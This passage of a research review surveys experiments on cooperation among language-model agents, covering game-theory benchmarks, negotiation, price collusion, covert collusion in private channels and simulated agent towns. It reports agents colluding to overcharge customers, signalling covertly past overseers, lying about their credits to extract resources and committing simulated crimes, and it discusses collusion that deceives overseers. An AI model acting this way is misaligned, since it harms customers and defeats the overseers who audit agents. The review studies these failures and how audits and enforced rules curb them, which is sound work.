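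The final test used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

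The average reflects several kinds of failure. Smith and colleagues saw agents make selfish decisions and lose track of the task, and the model sometimes produced unrelated text. Several teams said their agents had scored far higher in the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tailored their software to those scenarios. Gemma 2 9B was also much weaker than today's leading models, so 0.43 is a poor estimate of what those models could do.

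### High-stakes scenarios written as games

GT-HarmBench covers more dangerous situations. Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. They had GPT-5.1 pick out those that involved several parties and turn them into two-player games, which left 1,535 scenarios after filtering. In one, the model plays a defence minister who must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast sped up deployment.

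The 15 models mostly played against themselves, without communicating. On average, they made the choice that was best for both sides together in 61 per cent of cases, but the rate depended on the type of game:

| Game | Difficulty | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays, whatever the other side does | 47% | 2–98% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Each side prefers a different way of coordinating | 47% | 23–68% |
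| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best for both but risky alone | 57% | 20–85% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, and disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 36–92% |
| Coordination | Both sides must pick the same option | 80% | 50–92% |
| No Conflict | None | 100% | 96–100% |

The No Conflict scenarios serve the same purpose as the harmony game. Every model did well on them, so the low scores elsewhere probably don't come from a general inability to read the stories. However, there were only 28 of these scenarios, and they were the easiest.

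The prisoner's dilemma scores are harder to interpret. In the weapons scenario, accelerating is the best choice for the model's own side whatever the rival does, and a minister might want an adviser to recommend it. Cobben and colleagues count it as a failure because the joint result is worse. The score therefore measures concern for both sides rather than obedience to one, so a model that is well aligned with its principal could score badly.

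The story had a large effect. When Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. When they kept the story but added the payoffs as numbers, the models made the jointly best choice in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken less often, by about 11 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. Some models seem to cooperate only when their attention isn't drawn to what they would gain by defecting.

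Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between capability and cooperation. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, averaged 72 per cent, while GPT-5.2 averaged 63 per cent. Llama's score was among those that fell most when the numbers appeared, so its high average may reflect the wording of the options more than a stable preference.

Testing a model against itself also inflates its score. Scores were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. This is consistent with the study of 25 models, in which most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

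Six of the models also played versions of the games with remedies added to the prompt, such as messages, contracts, penalties and side payments. A mediator that privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the rate of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points. However, the models read in the prompt that the mediator could be trusted, which is often the hardest thing to establish in a real dispute. *CoopEval* (2026) also tests four remedies for sustaining cooperation, in four games.

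Some remedies led to more crashes in Chicken. With contracts, the share of games in which neither player swerved rose from 6 to 38 per cent, and with messages it rose to 26 per cent. A player who expects the other to swerve does best by driving straight on, so if both expect this, they crash. A promise to back down can therefore cause a crash in Chicken, even though it can help in other kinds of conflict.

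### Negotiation

In a matrix game, players choose from a fixed list of moves, but negotiators can propose their own terms. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then bargained with one another. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions tended to reach more deals, and agents with more dominant instructions tended to get a larger share of the value in the deals they made. This is evidence that a bargaining agent follows the style its owner asks for, but it does not show how agents would behave without such instructions.

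A high rate of agreement can hide a great deal of waste. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts while holding private information, and the study compared them with ideally rational bargainers in the same position:

| | Language models | Rational bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
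| Share of possible gains, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The models lost less than 5 per cent of the possible gains through failed or poor deals, and another 29 per cent because they took too long. The rational bargainers faced the same uncertainty and settled in less than half the rounds, so private information alone can't explain the delay. More capable models captured more of the gains and signed fewer contracts that left them worse off. Greater capability seems to help more reliably in this kind of trade than in the social dilemmas, perhaps because both sides profit from settling quickly.

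These figures may not carry over to other negotiations. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can change with the choice of model and the software around it, and therefore tests two models. Results also depend on what is being negotiated, since Hale and Gratch's staged disputes over a basketball jersey broke down far more often.

### Separating inability from unwillingness

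*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) has the best design for separating failures of cooperation from failures of competence. Its agents had to share information to earn money for their group, and sharing cost the sender nothing. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so selfish instructions could not explain a failure to share. They then automated one half of the task to test whether the agents could do the other half.

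Suppose a group of agents normally earns 40 per cent of the possible revenue, and software then answers every request for information. If revenue rises to 95 per cent, the agents knew what to ask for, and partners who did not answer had been holding them back. If it rises only to 45 per cent, the agents were probably bad at the task itself.

Several widely used models withheld information even though they understood the task and did it almost perfectly when sharing was automatic. A small bonus for sending information helped these models, while step-by-step procedures helped models that lacked the skill to do the task. Since such a small bonus was enough, the models that withheld information seem to have been indifferent to their partners rather than hostile.

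The other studies offer easier checks, each of which tests one explanation for a model's failure to cooperate. A harmony game can reveal that a model has misread the rules. Asking a model to predict its partner's move, as Akata and colleagues did, can reveal that it understands its partner but does not act on that understanding. Researchers can find out how much a model's behaviour depends on instructions by running the same game three times, once telling the model to maximise its own gain, once telling it to maximise the group's, and once giving it no goal. A model that passes the harmony game and cooperates when told to help the group, but defects when given no goal, is able to cooperate but not disposed to.

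## Experiments on collusion and the risk that cooperation research backfires

A language model that always cooperated would do well in most tests based on social dilemmas. But if two rival shops used it to set prices, the same tendency could lead both to overcharge customers. Experiments suggest that pricing agents can do this even when they aren't told to collude and don't exchange messages.

### Three ways cooperative skill can do harm

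Dafoe and colleagues raised three concerns about cooperative AI in 2020. The first is that cooperation benefits those who take part but may harm everyone else. For example, reputation systems on illegal online markets help criminals trust one another. Collusion, such as students sharing answers in an exam, is another example.

Their second concern is that the skills used in cooperation also help with coercion. An agent that understands what its partner wants can also work out what its partner fears. If it learns to make believable promises, it can also make believable threats.

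The third concern is that cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, so researchers may be unable to develop one without the others. People keep contracts partly because a court can punish them if they don't. Rivalry between groups has also encouraged cooperation within them. Training agents in competing teams may therefore teach them to attack other teams as well as to cooperate with their own.

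Dafoe and colleagues still think that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. They call this a hypothesis and give three arguments for it:

- Cooperation helps the cooperators directly and harms outsiders only as a side effect, so if everyone becomes better at it, the benefits will often outweigh the harm.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up.
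- Large cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic or warring ones, both in evolution, from single cells to animals, and in history, from tribes to states.

The first argument depends on the gains being widely shared, but customers of two colluding shops may have no agents of their own. Dafoe and colleagues accept that the argument's strength will vary with the social setting. The third argument shows that large groups are good at surviving and growing, not that they make people better off, and large states have also fought larger wars.

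### Whether gains in coercive skill cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to skill at chess. If two players improve equally, neither wins more often. They say this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth between parties.

Even then, the effort of coercion can be wasteful. Suppose two parties would normally split 100 evenly, and each can spend 10 on making threats. If only one does, it takes an extra 20 from the other and ends up with 60, leaving the other with 30. If both do, the threats cancel out and the split stays even, but each has only 40 after spending 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by making threats whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had made them.

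Equal gains can do more damage when the parties can bind themselves. In the commitment race described earlier, both sides demand too much and have to fight. Contracts also led to more crashes in GT-HarmBench's games of Chicken, though possibly through promises rather than threats. The crashes still show that giving both sides the same new power to commit can leave both worse off.

For destructive coercion, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence, arguing that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them became more careful with each other. But deterrence can make wars both rarer and deadlier. Suppose it cuts the chance of a war in a given decade from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but raises the deaths from 1 million to 100 million. The expected number of deaths per decade would then rise from 100,000 to 1 million. We could not tell from a few peaceful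 decades whether deterrence had lowered expected deaths. The claim that coercive gains cancel out is therefore least convincing for catastrophic risk.

### Pricing agents that avoid undercutting

Before anyone tested language models for collusion, economists had found that simpler programs could collude. In 2020, Calvano and co-authors studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates what each action will earn. The programs learned to keep prices high by responding to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually raising prices again over several periods. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. It was therefore unclear whether the result mattered outside the laboratory.

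Language models need no extra training to set prices. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. Each agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that its rival was a computer program. The agents could not send each other messages.

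The number of units that firm 1 sells depends on its own price, p₁, and its rival's price, p₂:

Units sold = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

Here e is about 2.718, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (the equilibrium of a single period) | 22 | 22 |
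| Both charge 1.93 (the price a monopolist would set) | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

The firms are in a social dilemma, since both prefer high prices but each gains by undercutting the other. Under the grim trigger strategy described earlier, they can keep prices at the monopoly level if a point in the next period is worth at least about 0.4 of a point now.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first told the agent not to undermine profitability, and the second told it that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the single-period equilibrium, but the first led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. A regulator who read either set of instructions would probably find nothing suspicious.

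The agents' attempts to avoid price wars seem to partly explain the higher prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues tested the effect of such sentences by returning to early points in the simulations and replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Planning to avoid a price war can therefore raise prices, but it came up too rarely in the original plans to show that it caused most of the increase.

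The results also held when Fish and colleagues added random noise, made demand unequal or used GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Firms might select for collusion without meaning to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers tuned agents' instructions to increase profit. The agents' pricing became more stable, and the behaviour carried over to markets they had not seen.

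### What weakens price collusion

Collusion is harder to sustain in larger or more varied markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents kept prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup was 36 per cent with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The unexpected rise from two agents to three is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution, since each extra firm should make collusion harder. When two agents had access to different data, the markup fell from 22 to 7 per cent. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting collusion, because the program could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate.

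Replacing the agents is a less reliable remedy. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small pilot with a recent model, GPT-6-Luna, in the market designed by Fish and colleagues. Collusion formed in three of five markets, and the researchers continued each of those three for ten more periods under different conditions. Both firms stayed within the price range that counted as collusion in all 30 periods when neither agent changed, in 9 when a new agent took over one firm, and in 1 when new agents took over both. Although the collusion had ended by the researchers' definition, customers were no better off, because the new agents had started with prices above the monopoly level.

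### Public rules and a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could stop collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The study reused a design from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms sold the same two products and often divided the market between them.

In the original design, the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. In equilibrium, the cheaper producer makes about 47 units of a product and its rival about 27, so the price is about 63. If each firm leaves one product to the other and acts as a monopolist in the one it keeps, output of each product falls to 60 units and the price rises to 70. Each firm's profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round.

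Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. They compared markets with no rules, markets where the prompt banned collusion, and markets with enforced public rules. To enforce the rules, an ordinary program checked for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. A firm that returned to competing could get a lower fine.

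| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Each column covers 90 runs. The ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching ones, so using models from different companies may not protect a market the way mixing a language model with a Q-learning program did.

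Under the enforced rules, collusion stops being profitable when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the extra profit. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. If the program detects this half the time, a fine of 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, costs the firm 315 on average, which is too little to cancel the gain. A fine of 75 per cent costs it 675 on average, which is enough.

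The result is encouraging, but the study's main measures of success were concentration and specialisation, which the program also checked for. Agents that learned to stay just below the program's thresholds would therefore appear to have stopped colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

Concentration is also an imperfect guide to harm, because a divided market can be cheaper for customers than a competitive one. In the earlier study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms did this with opposite products, total output of each product would be 85 units and the price would be 57.5, below the equilibrium price of 63.

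The rules also did not make the agents unwilling to collude. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. Society would need to keep enforcing such rules for as long as it used the agents, and the enforcer would have to be strong enough to make them pay the fines.

### Private channels between teammates

Collusion can also occur in teams that are supposed to share a goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had agents divide up software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. They gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They measured whether the pair gained an advantage over its teammates, and had another language model rate the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

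When the instructions did not mention collusion, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. Nakamura and colleagues call this collusion, but the count is weak evidence, because at least 11 would rise about a third of the time if a private channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down. The rating of the messages rose by a point or more in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models collude when told to than that they collude on their own.

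A private channel also lets the pair talk more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of extra communication from the effect of secrecy. Giving the control team a second public channel would help separate them.

Some agents planned collusion in their messages but then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. An overseer therefore has to check both messages and actions. Other research suggests that language models can signal to one another covertly, so messages that look innocent don't rule out collusion. In the hospital task, colluding groups achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, which is a reason to watch powerful agents most closely. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

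### Traits that might help cooperation but not collusion

Hendrycks and his co-author suggested in 2022 that researchers could avoid encouraging collusion by choosing the right traits to promote. A willingness to help strangers is useful in a large group that anyone can join, but less so in a cartel, which has to exclude outsiders. Openness and honesty also support cooperation without helping collusion much, since collusion often depends on secrecy and lies.

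None of the experiments above gave these traits to some agents and not to others, so they test the suggestion only indirectly. The pricing results count against part of it, because the agents studied by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without secrets or lies, by watching each other's public prices. Openness may have helped them collude, since collusion weakened when agents had different information. An agent that liked to help strangers might also help a rival firm by not undercutting it, unless it cared at least as much about the customers.

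The suggestion is more promising for collusion that relies on deceiving an overseer. For example, an agent assigned to check another's work might cover up faults that an honest checker would report. Auditing made collusion less common in the study by Nakamura and colleagues, which fits this idea, but the auditing imposed openness from outside. An agent with an honest disposition would have to report faults even when nobody was reading its messages. Collusion to deceive overseers matters more for catastrophic risk than collusion to raise prices, because a failure of oversight could let a dangerous system escape control, while high prices mostly cost people money.

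Dafoe and colleagues made a similar suggestion about tools. They thought that contracts between several parties might favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do, and that messages the receiver can ignore are unlikely to help with coercion. These features protect the parties themselves but do little for outsiders, since the members of a cartel agree to their contract and want to read each other's messages.

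To test this suggestion directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to be honest, open and helpful to strangers, leave another copy unchanged, and put both in a team task, a pricing market and an audit. If the suggestion is right, the trained copy should do better in the team task without overcharging more or hiding more faults.

### Whether it is capability research under another name

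Cooperation research could also backfire by speeding up AI in general, an effect known as a capabilities externality. A company could then present the gain in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often safety tests really measure general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who rated cooperative AI in 2022, were co-authors.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the single combination of test results that accounted for the most variation between models, about 71 per cent. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test.

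For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8, or 80 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean that the rankings were identical, and one of −100 per cent that they were reversed. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. Their results included:

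| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

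Models' general capability correlated with knowing what is right but not with behaving well. Cooperation may be similar, with scores on tests of cooperative skill correlating more closely with general capability than scores on tests of cooperative disposition. But Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions before they have been measured.

For cooperation, the closest comparison is GT-HarmBench, which found no clear link with capability across 15 models. With so few models, a rank correlation usually has to exceed about 50 per cent to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. GovSim scores probably do track capability to some extent, since the agents have to work out a sustainable catch.

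A correlation of this kind measures whether more capable models score better on a safety test, not whether work on cooperation makes models more capable. Training could improve scores on a test that has no correlation with capability and still make models better at manipulating people. To measure the externality, researchers would have to train a model to cooperate and compare its general abilities before and after, including its skill at deception and threats. If cooperation improved and the other abilities stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the method backfires.

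## Simulated societies of AI agents

Most of the experiments described so far involve a few agents and end after a few rounds. Some failures, such as a gradual loss of trust or a bad habit that spreads between agents, may appear only with more agents or more time. To look for them, researchers put groups of language-model agents into a simulated town or economy and let them interact. Populations built on different models have developed very differently under the same rules. But researchers usually report only a few runs, so the simulations are more useful for finding possible failures than for estimating how often they would occur.

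### How a simulated society works

Each agent consists of a language model and a store of memories, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. An ordinary program tracks the shared world, including where everyone is and what they own, and controls whose turn it is and who can hear whom. Some designs add a narrator, another language model that determines what happens when an agent tries something the program has no rule for, such as bribing a guard.

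The best-known early example is Smallville, a town of 25 agents that Park, Morris and colleagues built in the style of the computer game The Sims and described in *Generative Agents* (2023). They gave each agent a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships. The software recorded everything the agent experienced as a list of sentences. Before the agent acted, the software retrieved the most relevant, recent and important memories. From time to time, the language model drew general conclusions from these memories and added them to the list. It also planned the agent's day and revised the plan when something unexpected happened.

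Park and colleagues told one agent in a simulated town that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the agents passed on invitations, asked each other on dates and arrived at the right time. News can therefore spread among such agents without a script. But the researchers wanted to create believable characters, and did not claim that real people would behave the same way. The agents' most common errors were failing to retrieve a relevant memory, embellishing one, and speaking too formally. Failing to retrieve memories would matter in a study of cooperation, since an agent that cannot recall who cheated it may trust the cheater again.

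How many models write the dialogue also matters. *GenSim* (2024), a platform for up to 100,000 agents, can either have each agent produce its own lines or generate the whole conversation in a single model call. The second method needs fewer calls, but it is unsuitable for studying bargaining with private information, because the model that writes both sides has access to both sides' secrets.

### Cooperation across generations

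Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a much simpler society to study whether cooperation survives when successful agents pass on their strategies. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each and try to end up with as many as possible:

1. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy.
2. The agents play 12 rounds in changing pairs. One member of each pair, the donor, gives away as much as it likes, and the other receives twice that amount. The roles alternate from round to round.
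3. The donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner had given away in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.
4. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own.
5. The process continues for ten generations.

No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. Giving benefits an agent only if later donors reward it for having been generous, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. The agents also don't know which round is the last.

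In one round, a donor with 74 units met a recipient with 56. The recipient had just given away 60 per cent of its resources, and the donor's strategy was to reward generosity. If the donor gives half, it keeps 37 units and the recipient ends up with 130, so the pair's total grows from 130 to 167. The donor is 37 units poorer until another agent rewards it.

Gains compound over the 12 rounds. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 10 units. Average final holdings are about 394 units if every donor gives half, about 931 if every donor gives 60 per cent, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything. A modest difference in generosity can therefore produce a large gap in final wealth.

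Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models. They then repeated it with an option to punish, in which a donor could spend some of its units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's:

| Model | Average change in donations per generation (best run) | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the punishment option on wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 0.06% | Increase |
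| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | 14.29% | Large decrease |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 1.65% | Little change |

Even Claude's cooperation was unreliable, since it failed to develop in two of the five runs without punishment. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need to start above some threshold of generosity. The evidence for this is weak, because the two failed runs would have the two least generous starts by chance one time in ten. A run cost about $10 with Claude and 9 cents with Gemini, so testing the idea with more runs would be cheap.

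A donor that spends 10 units on punishment destroys 20 of the recipient's, so the pair loses 30. This explains why Gemini's populations became poorer. Claude's populations became richer although they almost never punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the difference may be due to chance.

Cooperation also depended on information about earlier partners. When donors could see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. A donor that sees only a small gift cannot tell whether the recipient was selfish or was refusing to reward a selfish agent. If donors treat both cases alike, they will punish agents that enforce the population's norms.

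Vallinder and Hughes compare the end of a generation to customers replacing agents that earn less than their rivals. If the comparison holds, the market could gradually make agents less cooperative without anyone intending it, as happened with GPT-4o in the experiments. However, the experiments used one model at a time, and real populations would contain several. Vallinder and Hughes also caution that other games or prompts could give different results.

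### Larger populations

Other researchers have built much larger societies. *Project Sid* (2024) put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft, where they took on specialised roles, changed collective rules and spread a religion. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated social networks with up to a million agents. According to *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), the AgentSociety system placed 10,000 agents in a virtual city to study topics such as political polarisation and responses to disasters.

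Longer simulations have usually been smaller. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes one called Agentopia, which covered ten simulated years in the lives of 100 agents but did not measure how their economy performed. The paper's own simulation ran 100 agents for weeks in a closed economy and measured inequality and how wages responded to shocks. According to the paper, earlier work had shown individual agents behaving plausibly but had not tested whether prices, wages and wealth behaved as they do in a real economy.

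In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) require a society of AI agents to have, besides a large population, agents with their own objectives, shared rules and the freedom to make decisions. They think no existing system meets all these conditions. The agents in Smallville and AgentSociety, for example, had cooperative goals, and a society without conflicting interests cannot show whether its members would resolve a conflict.

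Researchers have also reported norms emerging in these populations. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which groups of agents developed shared conventions, as well as collective biases that the individual agents lacked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents talking to one another formed "metanorms", which call for punishing those who fail to punish rule-breakers. But *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that similar behaviour does not prove that a norm exists, because a norm also depends on what agents expect of each other. Agents may all queue because they expect disapproval if they don't, or only because their shared model tends to produce queueing. The difference matters because a norm that rests on expectations may collapse if newcomers ignore it.

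### Five towns over 15 days

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days in *Emergence World*, the most detailed recent comparison of models. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four. The agents could visit more than 40 places, use over 120 software tools, exchange credits, and pass laws with a 70 per cent majority. They died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. Every town started with the same written rules, which banned theft, violence, arson and deception.

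The researchers counted completed thefts, assaults and arson attacks as crimes. They also had a language model search for deception and checked its findings against the simulation's records:

| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
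| All four | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The crime counts for Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini come from a DigiconAsia news report. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues list 237, so the counts are approximate.

The two towns that died out failed in different ways. Grok's agents committed many crimes and all died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents broke almost no rules but, according to DigiconAsia, neglected their basic needs and died within a week. A low crime rate can therefore reflect incompetence rather than cooperation.

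Claude's town had no crime but the most confirmed deception. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, although records showed that it still had credits. The deception count excludes 11 false statements agents made in declared experiments. Claude's agents also cast 98 per cent of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, which by the researchers' own standard suggests that they approved proposals with little scrutiny.

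The language model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the researchers could confirm only 12 when they checked the records. Some of the false alarms were accurate reports of another agent's crime. Agents also often offered to buy votes, but the researchers confirmed only two completed deals across all five towns. Studies that rely on a model to judge transcripts may therefore greatly overstate misconduct.

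In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third committed three, so an agent's model does not fully determine its behaviour. The Grok agents broke rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mostly law-abiding agents around them restrained them, but elsewhere describe the town's two Claude agents as living among a "high-violation majority". The mixed town had only three Grok agents and only one run was reported, so the drop could have many causes. Crime in the mixed town also levelled off, which could have happened because agents showed restraint or because most of them died.

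If surrounding agents do influence a model's behaviour, testing the model alone is not enough to show that it is safe in a group. Akkil and colleagues recommend having software block forbidden actions instead of relying on written rules. This fits the earlier pricing experiment, in which enforced rules reduced collusion but a written ban did not.

### Measurements and anecdotes

Some of the most widely repeated reports from Emergence World are anecdotes. Akkil and colleagues describe a Claude agent in the mixed town that cited the other Claude agent's research and built a brick monument to dead agents. Shaastra (2026), a science magazine, reports that two agents fell in love and that one voted to delete itself. These episodes show what the agents can produce, but nobody counted how often similar ones occurred. Love and sacrifice are common in fiction, so a language model could produce such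 scenes even if no long-term social process led to them.

The measured results have limits too. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general pattern was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and say the results are not a ranking. The press still presented them as one, as in Angelo's (2026) headline, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

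### Why believable behaviour is not enough

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents to simulate people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking whether the behaviour looked human. Most studies based their results on a single run, and none adequately tested how much the results depended on the simulation's settings.

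More careful comparisons often reveal differences between agents and people. When Yang and colleagues gave a comment an initial like or dislike, their agents followed it more strongly than people do. Researchers can also compare the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg point out that studies of social networks often check whether the agents' posts resemble real ones. For predicting the effect of a new recommendation algorithm, it matters more whether agents react to posts as real users would.

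A large population does not solve this problem if all its agents share a model. Suppose *n* agents each estimate something, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as reliable as that of this many independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 10,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 10. Adding a million more agents would hardly change it, because they would still make the same mistakes.

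Older simulations often had simple rules, so researchers could see why a pattern appeared. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move according to a rule about their neighbours, and anyone can trace how separate districts form. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language-model simulations can serve as thought experiments in this way, since nobody fully understands why the model makes each choice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness audits before researchers base scientific claims on such simulations.

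### Studying AI populations for their own sake

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only simulations that were meant to represent people. Vallinder and Hughes wanted instead to learn how AI agents might behave once companies deploy them. Lee and colleagues argue that populations of AI agents deserve study in their own right. If agents follow the crowd more than people do, that makes a simulation of voters less accurate, but it is a finding in a study of the agents themselves. It may even be realistic for simulated agents to share habits, because many deployed agents will probably run on the same few models.

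These studies still need validation, but against deployed agents instead of people. The simulated agents should have instructions, tools and incentives similar to those of the real ones. An agent that burns down a virtual police station may be treating the town as a game, and the same model might behave differently when managing a company's accounts. The criticism of single runs also applies, since a population of AI agents can turn out differently each time.

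The best argument for these simulations is that they can find failures before deployment, when they are easier to fix. One run is enough to show that a failure is possible, though it gives little evidence of how likely the failure is. Researchers could, for example, reproduce the false pleas for credits in Claude's town with two agents, run the situation hundreds of times, and vary the model, the wording and whether the recipient can check the sender's balance. If the deception persisted, they could look for it among deployed agents that share a budget. A run without failures is much less reassuring, because a failure may appear only with a different mix of models or in a longer run.

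## Observations of deployed agents

Automated agents have also done harm together outside experiments and simulations. Petrol margins in Germany rose where neighbouring rivals had both adopted pricing software, trading programs deepened a stock market crash in 2010, and in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers. Like a single run of a simulated society, such a case proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how likely it is. It sometimes also shows how large the failure was, but seldom what would have prevented it.

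### Petrol prices and the Flash Crash

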